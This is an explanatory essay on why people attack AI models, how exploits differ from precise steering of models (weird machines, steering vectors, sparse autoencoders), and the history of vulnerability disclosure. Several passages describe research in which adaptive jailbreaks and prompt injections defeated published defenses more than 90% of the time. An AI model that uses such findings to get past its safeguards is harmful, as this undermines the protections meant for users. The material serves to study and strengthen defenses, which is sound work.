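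Few people in the group had a professional reason to attack models, apart from some who worked on corporate red teams or in research. Social rewards were more common. Many mentioned the credit they got for a good post, and one had reached about 100,000 people with a rap song that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*. But the interviewers had asked directly about outside rewards, so it's hard to know how many would have mentioned credit unprompted. For a former improv performer, publishing the results and answering the replies was part of the play, which would be hard to record on a questionnaire that lists fun and recognition as separate options.

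Inie and colleagues also collected the metaphors people used for attacking a model. Most often, people described the model as a fortress, and spoke of bypassing a guard, getting around walls and finding back doors. The next most common metaphor was an object they could push around or back into a corner. Some people described the model as a vehicle to steer, hijack or derail, and others as a cake with morality baked into it. The model was also described as a captive or servant. One participant talked about subjugating AI agents and later asked the researchers to keep that remark anonymous.

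These images suggest different ideas of success. An attacker who breaks into a fortress has succeeded once inside, while one who takes over a vehicle still has to drive it somewhere. But I would not read too much into one person's choice of words. The participants said things like "steering the model", and the researchers added the vehicle. Several participants also switched between images.

### Who is missing from the studies

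Inie and colleagues first approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked them to suggest others. This is a sensible way to find experts, but it favors people who enjoy public attention and have nothing they want to hide.

A broader survey of chatbot users, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), found three about equally common motives for jailbreaking: exploring the chatbot's abilities and limits (129 people), entertainment (121), and getting specific information (120). People in the last group wanted an answer the chatbot wouldn't give them, and many probably had no interest in how the jailbreak worked or in telling the developer about it. Getting specific information was rarely a motive for the enthusiasts, who had usually picked their forbidden question for the challenge.

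In the survey of chatbot users, slightly more men than women had tried jailbreaking, and their motives differed slightly. But women are nearly absent from the studies of hackers and bug hunters. Madarie surveyed six women but left them out of the analysis because there were so few. The two surveys by Akgul and colleagues had two women each, and all 24 interviewees were men. Only 5% of Bugcrowd's respondents in 2026 were women. These studies are therefore fairly good evidence of why young men hack, but very little evidence of whether women do it for the same reasons.

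Inie and colleagues suggest that women are less interested in tinkering with technology, which they say earlier research has often found. Their own recruitment points to a further explanation, because they approached twelve people who were not men and already did this kind of work, and only four agreed to an interview. The other eight were evidently interested enough in tinkering, and nobody knows why they didn't want to talk to researchers about it. Surveys of current hackers also exclude those who have left. Brigitte Lewis, a former sociology lecturer who became a penetration tester, told Bugcrowd that women in the industry earn less, face more discrimination and leave in large numbers.

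### When probing becomes a job

A hobbyist who gets bored or upset can stop, but an employee often has to keep working through a list of harms that someone else drew up. Few studies have asked paid AI red teamers why they do the work, and those that exist are mostly about what the work is like.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. They included employees of technology companies, outsourced testers, university researchers and product managers. Their average age was 26, more than half had been doing this work for less than a year, and two were women. The interviews covered daily routines and how organizations resist or ignore the results, so they offer little evidence of what drew people to the job. Many participants were also too new to the work to say much about how their motives had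 changed.

The work can be very unpleasant. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* describes how a tester may have to play a terrorist or a sex trafficker, invent a plan such a person might follow, and then judge how harmful the model's answer is. Content moderators also see terrible things all day, but testers have to help produce them.

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes mental health a workplace safety issue. They cite another team's interviews, in which red teamers reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Two testers wrote in the Boston Globe about a gruesome image that they expected to remember for far too long.

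To show that acting out a cruel scene with a machine can hurt people, Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman when she made mistakes. The volunteers showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker but still measurable when they could communicate with her only through text, which is closer to what a chatbot tester does. The experiment is decent evidence of short-term stress but much weaker evidence of lasting damage. For that, the paper relies partly on studies of slaughterhouse workers and of soldiers who had killed people, which seem too far removed from typing prompts to tell us much.

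Not all testers suffer. Red teamers in a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, felt positively about their tasks, according to Pendse and colleagues. The amount of exposure and the type of content probably both matter, but nobody seems to have measured either well. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* noted in 2024 that there was little empirical research on the psychological effects.

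Paid work can also take away some of the rewards hobbyists enjoy. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed posted screenshots, borrowed each other's tricks and got credit for them. Companies often encourage or require red teamers to keep their findings confidential, so a tester who spends a week on a horrible subject may never be able to tell anyone outside the company what came of it. At DEF CON, four red teamers from Meta asked the audience to be kind to their red teams, which suggests that the paid work can be hard on people.

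None of these studies followed the same people from hobby to job, so they can't show whether a salary replaces curiosity with money as a motive. Any difference between hobbyists and employees could arise because different people choose to become employees. Freedom to choose the target may matter more than pay.

### A professional who attacks for fun

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini writes in *Why I attack* (2024) that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys solving puzzles, and "a defense is just a puzzle waiting to be solved". He doesn't claim to be driven by a basic wish to do good. People who want to do good, he writes, become public defenders or care for the elderly. Carlini was working at Google DeepMind when he wrote this, after Ben Zhao, a professor whose defenses he had broken, criticized him on a public chat server.

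Carlini's second reason is that nobody can fix a flaw without knowing about it, so somebody has to look, and he seems to be one of the few people who really want to. Some attacks fool a machine-learning model by making tiny changes to an input, such as a photograph. Carlini thinks he has coauthored more papers breaking defenses against these attacks than everyone else in the field combined.

This is one man's account, and he wrote it to answer the charge that he didn't care about the consequences of his work. That gave him a motive to stress his good intentions. Instead he put fun first, which makes the account more believable. His earlier behavior also fits. In the early 2010s he found about a hundred flaws in websites and reported them to the developers. He sometimes got a bounty, and he mostly published nothing, because he thought there was little to learn from each individual bug. Someone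 who cared mainly about reputation would probably have written more of them up. (He did mention the hobby on the front page of his own website.)

In Latent Space's podcast episode *Why you should write your own LLM benchmarks*, the hosts asked Carlini why he doesn't build defenses if he wants systems to be secure, a question suggested by DeepMind's head of security. Carlini replied that he had tried, because his doctoral thesis had to include a chapter on a defense, and he hadn't enjoyed it. He argued that people should consider how valuable a job is multiplied by how much they could achieve in it. He could retrain as a doctor, for example, but he thinks he would work nine to five and then go home to work on what he enjoys, so he would do less good than someone who had always wanted to practice medicine.

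The argument is reasonable for Carlini, who is exceptionally good at attacking things, but it works less well as advice to a whole field. If breaking things is more fun than protecting them, and everyone does what they find fun, there will be too many attacks and too few repairs. Carlini partly accepts this, and says that people who can get excited about defenses should build them. He also thinks that, at least in machine learning, too few people currently work on attacks.

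He may attack systems instead of defending them because it's fun, but concern about real harm helps him choose which ones to attack. He told Latent Space that researchers, including him, had spent years writing papers about attackers with unrealistic powers, because hardly anyone was using machine learning for anything that mattered. Once people were, he and his colleagues deliberately turned to real products. For each new system, they would go through a list of about ten bad things that could happen to it, such as someone stealing the model or slipping harmful material into its training data. Usually nothing came of it. A survey that asks for one main motive would record only the fun and miss his concern about harm.

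Carlini recommends the work to anyone who likes puzzles, and thinks trying to break a system is the best way to learn how it works. He reasons that the people who built it presumably don't know of any way to break it, so an attacker who finds one must understand the system better than they do.

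## How does breaking a system differ from knowing how to steer it?

Breaking a system takes only one input that makes it fail. Steering it means changing its behavior in an intended direction by a predictable amount, which usually takes far more knowledge. Some attackers succeed because they understand a system better than its builders, as Carlini believes all successful attackers must, but others succeed by luck or trial and error. Computer scientists can state the difference between breaking and steering exactly for ordinary software, but for AI models they depend on experiments, which have so far produced many successful attacks and far fewer examples of precise steering.

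### The machine that nobody designed

In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien (2017) starts from the program the programmer meant to write. Any real computer has limited memory, so one can describe the design of any program as a finite-state machine, which is a list of the states the program may be in and a table showing which state follows each input. Dullien calls this the intended machine, and it often exists only in the programmers' heads. The code they write is an emulator, which makes a general-purpose computer behave like the intended machine.

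The computer can be in far more states than the design needs. Some match a state of the intended machine. Others are brief stages between two such states, such as the moment when a program has saved a customer's name but not yet the address. The rest are weird states, which have no meaning in the design. Programming mistakes are probably their most common cause, though faulty hardware can also cause them.

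A program in a weird state keeps running. It applies its usual instructions to data they weren't written for, and each new input changes that data. Whoever sends the inputs now has an unusual computer to program, which Dullien calls a weird machine. Its instructions arise by accident from how the original program works and are undocumented. An exploit is a program for the weird machine, written as a series of inputs, that breaks a security rule of the intended machine.

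The intended machine behind Ana's web shop had no state in which she was reading a stranger's invoice, but she put the server into such a state by changing one digit of the invoice number. Her weird machine was unusually easy to program, because each number she typed brought up the invoice with that number.

### From a crash to an exploit

Most weird machines are much less convenient, and a researcher may at first see only a crash. On Dullien's definitions, such a crash shows that the program can reach a weird state, but not that anyone can choose what happens next. To do that, someone has to work out which states can follow and find inputs that take the program through them to a chosen result. A working exploit demonstrates this control directly. In *Exploit Programming*, Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) call exploits constructive proofs because they show that a system can do something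 supposedly impossible by making it do it.

Breaking a system and steering it can overlap. Bratus and colleagues include crashes among the unforeseen results that an attacker can program. If a hospital's server has to stay available, someone who can crash it at will needs no further control over it to break a security rule.

Dullien uses a small example to show that control over a system can depend heavily on details of the code. A server stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. Anyone who sends a stored password gets the matching secret, and the server then deletes the pair. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, and an attacker who makes *n* guesses should have at most an *n* in 4.3 billion chance of getting someone else's secret.

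Dullien wrote this server in two versions. One keeps the pairs in a plain table and searches it from top to bottom. The other is more efficient because each entry also contains a pointer, a number that gives the location of the next entry. Dullien then lets the attacker pause the program at any moment and flip one bit of its memory, outside a few protected cells.

In the version with pointers, one bit flip is enough. The attacker stores a few pairs, waits for the victim to store one, and flips a bit so that a pointer is off by one. The program then reads one of the attacker's own secrets as a password. When the attacker sends that secret, the server clears the wrong cells and overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker then sends that number and receives the victim's secret.

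Dullien proves that the flip is almost useless to an attacker in the version with the plain table. An attacker without the flip could achieve the same thing by sending at most 10,000 extra messages, which adds only about two in a million to the chance of guessing the password. Both versions do the same job, and a flipped bit can put either into a weird state, but it gives the attacker control only in the other version.

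This proof covers a tiny program and a single flipped bit. Dullien thinks such statements are extremely difficult to make about complex software, and experts have often been wrong about them. Much of the field believed that certain flaws in the mail program Sendmail and the web server Apache were useless to attackers, until somebody exploited them. A researcher who can't turn a crash into an exploit has therefore shown very little about whether someone else could.

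### A toy machine with five steps

Suppose a flaw puts a program into a weird state, where it accepts four inputs, A, B, C and D. The sequence C, A, A, D, B reaches the attacker's goal, and any wrong letter halts the program. Of the 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 possible five-letter sequences, 1,023 halt the program, so an attacker who doesn't know the right one has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing it.

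Someone who types at random succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average, and the chance of at least one success in 1,024 tries is about 63%. Someone who knows the transition table, which shows where each letter leads from each state, succeeds every time.

Partial knowledge helps an attacker a great deal. If an error message reveals the step at which the program halted, the attacker can work out the letters one at a time. Each step has at most three wrong letters, so the attacker fails at most 15 times before succeeding, and needs 8.5 tries on average. The attacker would learn almost nothing from a thousand identical crashes that didn't show where the program halted.

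An attacker who finds the right sequence by chance can also record it and replay it successfully without knowing why it works, as long as nothing changes. If the flaw leaves the program at the third step instead of the first, an attacker with the table sends A, D, B and reaches the goal, while one replaying the recording sends C and the program halts.

### Four grades of knowledge about an AI model

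Nobody has a transition table for a large language model. Anyone can read the weights of an open-weight model, but they don't reveal in any readable form how it will respond to a whole class of inputs. There is no exact intended machine to compare it with either. As Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out, "harmful" content has no formal definition. Researchers have to collect evidence instead, and how much they need depends on what they want to claim. It helps to separate four grades of knowledge:

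| What someone knows | What they can say | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | The model gave a bad answer to this input | The exact input, the answer and the model version |
| A failure rate | It fails on 12 of 100 inputs of this kind | A defined set of inputs, a rule for what counts as failure, and enough tries |
| An explanation | It will fail on these new inputs but not on those | Predictions written down before the test |
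| A predictable change | This setting will halve the failures and leave the rest alone | Tests at several strengths, on new inputs, with checks for side effects |

A prompt that produces one forbidden answer demonstrates only one failure, even though red teamers often talk about steering a model. Even that failure needs a careful record, because models usually answer with some randomness and companies update hosted models without announcing it. A prompt that works one day may not work the next. Someone also has to decide whether the answer really was a failure. Rando and colleagues note that many automated judges count anything except a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. Non-experts also struggle to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work.

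Estimating a failure rate takes more tests than people might expect. If a model passes 100 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a product that handles a million such requests a day would fail on about 30,000 of them. The rate also applies only to the kind of input tested. The same toy machine has a success rate of 1 in 1,024 for random typing and 100% for someone with the table.

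Researchers have to test an explanation in ways that could prove it wrong. Suppose a model praises a user's bad poem, and a researcher suspects that it flatters people about their own work. If so, the model should praise the same poem less when the user says a stranger wrote it. If the praise stays the same, the model may just judge poetry badly. Collecting more examples of the model praising users' bad poems would not show which explanation is right.

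Changing the model predictably requires even more. The researcher would have to predict how much an adjustment will reduce the flattery, then show that it does so for essays and business plans too, without making the model rude about good poems.

### Defenses that looked sound

Attacks are particularly good at showing that a reported failure rate is too low. Carlini and three colleagues examined 13 published defenses against tiny changes to images that fool image-recognition models. They report in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020) that they broke all 13. Ten of the papers had included an attack designed for their own defense, which was an improvement on earlier work. But those attacks were too weak, and the defenses failed in much the same way as older ones.

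Many attacks on images rely on the gradient, which shows how the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, so the attacker can tell which changes will help. The broken defenses often made the gradient useless without eliminating the images that fooled the model. In the toy machine, this would be like removing the error message. The attacker would need about a thousand tries instead of eight or nine, but the sequence C, A, A, D, B would still work. The researchers who built these defenses knew about the problem and argued at length that they had avoided it.

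Carlini doesn't accuse these researchers of cheating. Attacking a defense properly is difficult, and reviewers often lack the expertise to notice a weak attempt. Someone who has spent six months building a defense also has little reason to look hard for a way to break it, because finding one would leave them with nothing to publish.

Language models brought similar problems. Because engineers can rarely patch a flaw in a model directly, researchers have proposed defenses such as extra instructions, additional training and filters. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defenses that rely on clearer instructions to the model,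 a standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The original tests often used fixed lists of prompts that had worked against older models. A defense can pass such a test by blocking only those prompts, as can happen with public benchmarks. Dullien similarly compares blocking one technique for exploiting a software flaw to banning one idiom in a programming language. The attacker has to find another way to write the same thing, but may need to do so only once.

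The researchers chose which defenses to attack, so these results don't show what share of all published defenses would fail. Nasr and colleagues also used plenty of computing power and held a competition with more than 500 human attackers, because they wanted to know whether a defense could be beaten, not how much effort it would take. A defense that makes attacks require ten times the resources may still be worth having. Carlini and his colleague Florian Tramèr took part in the 2020 study, the 2025 tests and the paper by Rando and colleagues, so much of this criticism comes from a small circle. That matters less than it would for an opinion, since other researchers can run the attacks themselves.

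### When nobody knows why an attack works

Bratus and colleagues think the best "attack papers" mainly describe a hidden mechanism in the target, with the attack itself almost an afterthought. A reader learns which other attacks the same mechanism would allow. Bratus and colleagues complain that academics look down on attack papers because they assume the papers only document break-ins.

A jailbreak often comes with no such mechanism. Many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had no idea why their prompts worked. Automated attacks don't require an explanation either. The attacking program can build on its most promising prompts, much as an attacker can use an error message to work through the toy machine's letters. It ends up with a working input, but perhaps no explanation that a person would recognize.

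Rando and colleagues argue that the field has struggled even to understand why models are vulnerable. Automated methods found better attacks than people did on image models, but in the work they reviewed, human experts still outperformed automated methods on language models, often by trying things that are hard to describe mathematically. Success also became harder to define. If a user asks a model to repeat harmful text and it does, the model has produced harmful text, but the result teaches researchers little.

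Attackers sometimes understand why a whole class of defenses fails. Carlini's explanation of why the 2020 defenses failed also covered the failures of two years earlier, and it predicts that any other defense that only hides the gradient will fail. But it doesn't explain why tiny changes to an image fool the model, or how to prevent that.

### Turning up a feature

Researchers who want more control than a prompt gives them can change a model's internal calculations. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which represents a direction such as "more about baseball". In the simplest method, the researcher adds it to the activations at one layer:

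new activations = old activations + α × steering vector

The number α sets the strength of the steering. If steering worked perfectly, a researcher could predict from α how much the model's behavior would change.

One way to find such directions is to train a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, which describes the activations as a sum of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries of up to about 34 million features for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each piece of a word.

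*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature that was most active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* presented the result to a wider audience. A less famous example is better evidence of control, because someone who understood the feature involved could have predicted the model's exact answer. The researchers gave the model a short program that multiplied 1 by 2, and turned up a feature associated with addition. The model answered 3 and explained that the program returned the sum.

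But these were selected examples, and a feature's label may describe only its most extreme uses. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that Anthropic's own scoring method rates the bridge as irrelevant to a typical text where the bridge feature is active. The critic compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". Turning a feature up to ten times its maximum may therefore reveal little about what it normally does.

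Anthropic tested steering more systematically later that year in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), using 29 features, mostly related to social bias and politics, and strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model did about as well as usual on a general knowledge test. Beyond that range, its accuracy fell sharply, and the model sometimes became unusable.

Some effects were unexpected even within the safe range. Turning up a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9 points. Two features related to neutrality reduced bias in all nine categories tested. The researchers concluded that you can't always predict what turning up a feature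 will do from the texts in which it is active.

### Simple prompts against internal methods

The 2024 experiments barely compared steering with easier alternatives. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for 500 concepts on two sizes of Gemma 2, Google's open-weight model. The researchers gave the model ordinary instructions and used each method to try to work a given concept into the answer. Another model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was.

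Wu and colleagues combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. An answer that scores 2, 2 and 0 gets a total of 0, though its ordinary average would be 1.33. A model that talks fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge when someone wants a pancake recipe therefore gets no credit. They also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

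| Method | What it does | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model in words to include the concept | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights on examples | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both detection and steering | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
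| Sparse autoencoder | Turns up a feature from a large dictionary | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | Learns the direction that best separates texts with and without the concept | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting outperformed the other methods by a wide margin. The linear probe was among the best methods for recognizing a concept but among the worst for producing it, so a direction inside the model can be an excellent sign that a concept is present without being a good way to change what the model writes.

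The success of prompting also shows that people can steer a system without knowing how it works inside. Developers train models to follow instructions, so asking a model to talk about baseball is an effective way to make it do so. The four grades of knowledge therefore don't follow a strict order, because someone may be able to produce a change reliably without being able to explain it. But a prompt has no obvious equivalent of α, and AxBench measures how well each method works, not whether anyone could have predicted the size of the effect.

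The poor result for sparse autoencoders may partly reflect poor labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labeled features by matching them to tags that users had put on online forum posts. With these labels and a separate strength for each feature, steering came close to the LoRA score but still didn't match prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering an exercise in controlled damage, which they think makes it more useful for research than for products.

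Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison probably overstates how well the method works, because they kept the 50 best matches between features and labels from each forum, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from an existing list. Prompting also scored better with the new labels, which suggests that some of the concepts were easier. But the gap between prompting and feature steering almost closed when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the concept appeared, so the better labels seem to have helped.

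### How predictable is the change?

Three other works from 2026 come closer to measuring predictability. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tests a measure called linear accessibility, which is roughly how closely a concept inside the model lines up with the words the model can produce. Researchers can calculate it before they try to steer anything. Across 24 groups of concepts, its correlation with the strength of the steering effect was between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the model. This is good evidence that researchers can predict which concepts will respond well to steering, but weaker evidence that they can predict how much a particular answer will change.

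Averages can also hide failures, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures both the average change in the model's preference for the intended answer and the share of cases in which steering weakens that preference. Suppose steering raises the preference by 2 points in 80 cases and lowers it by 3 points in the other 20. The average change is (80 × 2 − 20 × 3) / 100 = 1 point in the right direction, even though steering moves the model away from the intended answer in a fifth of cases.

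Steering can also work for reasons other than the expected one. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes an experiment with a vector meant to make a Llama model perform a particular task. The vector had a normalized effect of 0.824, while four comparison vectors of the same size had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. The vector's direction therefore mattered, and a random vector of the same size would presumably not have worked. The effect was less specific in a second model.

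The researchers then swapped which label stood for which answer. If the vector had represented the correct answer, its effect should have switched to the new label. The unsteered model followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse with them, and part of it stayed with the old label. Someone who had measured only the 0.824 might have thought they understood the vector, and would have wrongly predicted that its effect would switch.

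The side effects of steering need their own tests. Goyal and Daumé separate three things that steering should preserve: the model's fluency and unrelated abilities, its closely related behavior, and that related behavior when the inputs change. In their example, a model steered to stop refusing harmless questions should still refuse dangerous ones, including when someone phrases them in an unfamiliar way. A developer who tests only harmless questions could mistake a model that refuses nothing for a success.

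### Is breaking easier than building?

Security researchers often say they think differently from builders. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argues that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. He recalls a children's ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants by mail. A friend was surprised that anyone would mail ants, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address a customer wrote on the card.

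Several readers disagreed in the comments, arguing that engineers must also think about failure, since bridges would fall down otherwise. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, suggested a better distinction. Engineers mostly consider floods, lightning and worn parts, while security people consider an intelligent opponent who chooses the worst possible combination. The dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* makes a similar point about weird states, which are far harder to avoid when someone is searching for them than when they arise by accident. The toy machine's bad sequence might never occur in ordinary use, but an attacker with an error message would find it in an afternoon.

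The mindset mainly helps people notice things. Schneier describes a student in a security course who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and wondered whether a thief could do the same. Her suspicion was a good one, but she hadn't demonstrated a failure. Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* discusses another reaction, since some people would ask what harm a few unwanted ants could do. Dullien's list of supposedly useless flaws is a good reason not to dismiss a failure just because nobody has found a use for it.

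Builders are bad judges of their own work. Schneier writes in *Schneier's Law* that anyone, from an amateur to the best cryptographer, can create an algorithm that they can't break themselves. He traces the idea to Charles Babbage in 1864. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier describes a client with no cryptographic training who insisted on designing his own encryption. Schneier's company broke it in a day. The client fixed it, and the company broke the new version in two days. If the company had given up after the first afternoon, it would have given a bad algorithm a favorable review.

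The usual argument is that breaking a system is easier than building a secure one because an attacker needs to find just one faulty part, while the builder has to get every part right. Schneier compares a secure system to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. If a system has 100 parts, each with an independent 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is about 37%.

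This argument is about how many chances an attacker gets, and doesn't mean every attack is easy. Writing a program for a weird machine can take great skill, because the attacker has to discover its instructions while using them. Builders can sometimes remove the attacker's chances altogether, however clever the attacker is, as Dullien did with the plain table. But Dullien could write down exactly what the server should never do, and nobody has managed that for a general-purpose language model.

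Someone who wants to steer a model precisely faces much the same problem as a builder. The change has to appear wherever it should and nowhere else, so a few good examples aren't enough, and one bad side effect can spoil the result. The work may also require two ways of thinking that are hard to combine. Emmett Shear, a programmer responsible for both building and securing his company's product, commented under Schneier's essay that he couldn't do both on the same day and that trying to gave him a headache.

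## Who should be told about a flaw, and in what order?

Most security researchers now practice coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor about a flaw before telling the public. This is a compromise between people who wanted to keep flaws secret and people who wanted to publish them immediately. It works well if the vendor replies and nobody leaks the flaw, but researchers still disagree about what to do when something goes wrong.

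### Locks, rogues and milk

The argument over who should be told about a flaw is older than computers. At the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London, rival locksmiths tried to open each other's best locks, usually in front of a crowd. According to Churchill's *Spectacles of Security*, the most celebrated was an American, Alfred Charles Hobbs. Some people worried that discussing weak locks so openly would teach burglars their trade.

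Charles Tomlinson answered them in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), a book he edited and Hobbs and Dodd wrote. "Rogues are very keen in their profession," he argued, and they knew about lockpicking long before locksmiths discussed it. He thought honest people needed the facts more, because the dishonest would be the first to use them. He compared this to a recent scare about watered-down milk in London. Timid people had feared that exposing the fraud would teach it to others, but the milkmen already knew how.

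Tomlinson's argument depends on the rogues already knowing, which is plausible for burglars and milkmen but may be false for a software flaw that one researcher found last night. A burglar who read the book also had to practice and then go to the building, while a published exploit can let an unskilled person attack thousands of computers from home.

### Why researchers began publishing everything

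In the early years of the internet, researchers usually reported flaws quietly. A practitioner who was finding flaws in 1992 recalls in flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure* that they were "very hush". After 1988, researchers could send reports to CERT/CC, which checked each one, told the vendor, and published the details only when a fix was available. Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, explains that vendors therefore had no reason to hurry and left many flaws unfixed for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish.

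From 1993, the Bugtraq mailing list let researchers disclose flaws without going through CERT/CC or the vendors. Administrators wanted the details for their own reasons. In a Bugtraq thread titled "Full Disclosure works, here's proof", the system administrator Randy Bias (1994) wrote that it was unwise to install a patch unless you needed it. An administrator who knows only that a flaw is serious can't easily tell whether they need the patch.

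Schneier, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), explains the vendors' behavior economically: a flaw mostly harms customers, so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem. He writes that vendors ignored private reports, dismissed announcements without details as theoretical, and fixed flaws only after researchers published full details. This is one participant's memory, not a measurement, but it fits Microsoft's dismissal of the Windows NT password flaw in 1997.

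### Five days to reply

In October 2000, a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, a set of rules for dealing with vendors. Under these rules, a researcher e-mails the vendor and waits five working days for an answer. If none comes, the researcher should publish. A vendor that answers can have much longer to fix the flaw, as long as it updates the researcher at least every five working days.

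The policy treats advance notice as a favor. To vendors who wanted more than five days, it replied that they weren't technically entitled to any. In return for the favor, a researcher could expect public credit and perhaps a free copy of the software. The policy strongly discouraged payment, which might look like extortion. (Many companies now offer it through bug bounties.)

This version incorporated more than 400 suggestions from readers. It relaxed the timetable and required more communication, which was probably the right trade because outsiders can easily tell whether a vendor has answered an e-mail but rarely how long a fix should take.

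### Microsoft against "information anarchy"

Five worms, including Code Red and Nimda, spread widely in the year before October 2001. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, accused the security community of arming the people who wrote these worms. He pointed out that each worm used a flaw for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and that some copied the published code and even the file names.

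Culp also denied that such instructions helped anyone else. Administrators needed a patch, and they could install it without knowing how the flaw worked, just as people can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. Publicity hadn't frightened them into installing patches either. Vendors had released the patches before the worms appeared, some of them a year earlier, but few people had installed them.

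The copied code is strong evidence that publication made the worms easier to write. It is weaker evidence that secrecy would have prevented them, because an attacker can often find a flaw by comparing a program before and after the patch. The early patches also slightly support Culp's opponents, because full disclosure was supposed to make vendors fix flaws, and these vendors had fixed them.

Other writers disputed the aspirin comparison. *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack* said that published details were sometimes an administrator's last hope of getting management to take security seriously. SecurityFocus' *The Realities of Disclosure* objected that an agreement to withhold details would bind only the companies that signed it.

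Culp compared publishing instructions for exploiting flaws to yelling "fire" in a crowded movie house. Schneier replied that there actually was a fire. But they agreed on more than this exchange suggests. Schneier also wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice, and he considered it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use attack tools. He opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems such as air traffic control. They disagreed mainly about demonstration code, which Schneier wanted researchers to publish because it stops vendors from denying a flaw and lets others check whether the patch works.

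### The window of exposure

Schneier explains the dispute with a graph of a flaw's danger over time. The danger grows as more people learn about the flaw, and jumps when someone writes a tool that exploits it. It falls after the patch, but never to zero, because some people don't install it. He calls the area under the graph the window of exposure, and both sides want to make it as small as possible.

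Whether it is safer to tell only the vendor about a flaw or to publish it depends partly on whether criminals already know about it. In an invented example, suppose a flaw does 1 unit of harm a day while a few criminals know about it and 20 units a day once everyone does, and the harm stops with the patch. If the vendor takes 400 days to fix a secret flaw but 10 days to fix a public one, secrecy leads to 400 units of harm and publication leads to 200. But if no criminal knows about the flaw, secrecy leads to no harm, while publication still leads to 200 units.

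A researcher could instead tell the vendor privately and promise to publish in 30 days. If the vendor fixes the flaw by then, the harm is at most 30 units. But the vendor has to believe the promise. Shostack + Friends Blog's *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) argued, against Schneier, that the threat of publication makes vendors act. Schneier accepted much of this a year later, but added that private notice works only as long as researchers are willing to publish.

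### Why "responsible" became "coordinated"

Supporters of this compromise called it responsible disclosure. The name implied that a researcher who published early was irresponsible, but it implied nothing about a vendor who ignored a report for a year. *Address bar and the sea of darkness* (2010), a blog post, complains that some leading supporters of responsible disclosure took six months to two years to fix even fairly simple, high-risk flaws. They seldom faced criticism for these delays, while researchers who refused to wait faced insults and threats.

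"Coordinated disclosure" describes what the two sides do without judging either of them in advance. CERT/CC used the older term, "responsible disclosure", in the title of a 2008 case study, but by 2017 its main handbook was *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017). RCE Security, a firm that looks for flaws, still uses "responsible" in its *Disclosure Policy*.

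### From finding to publication

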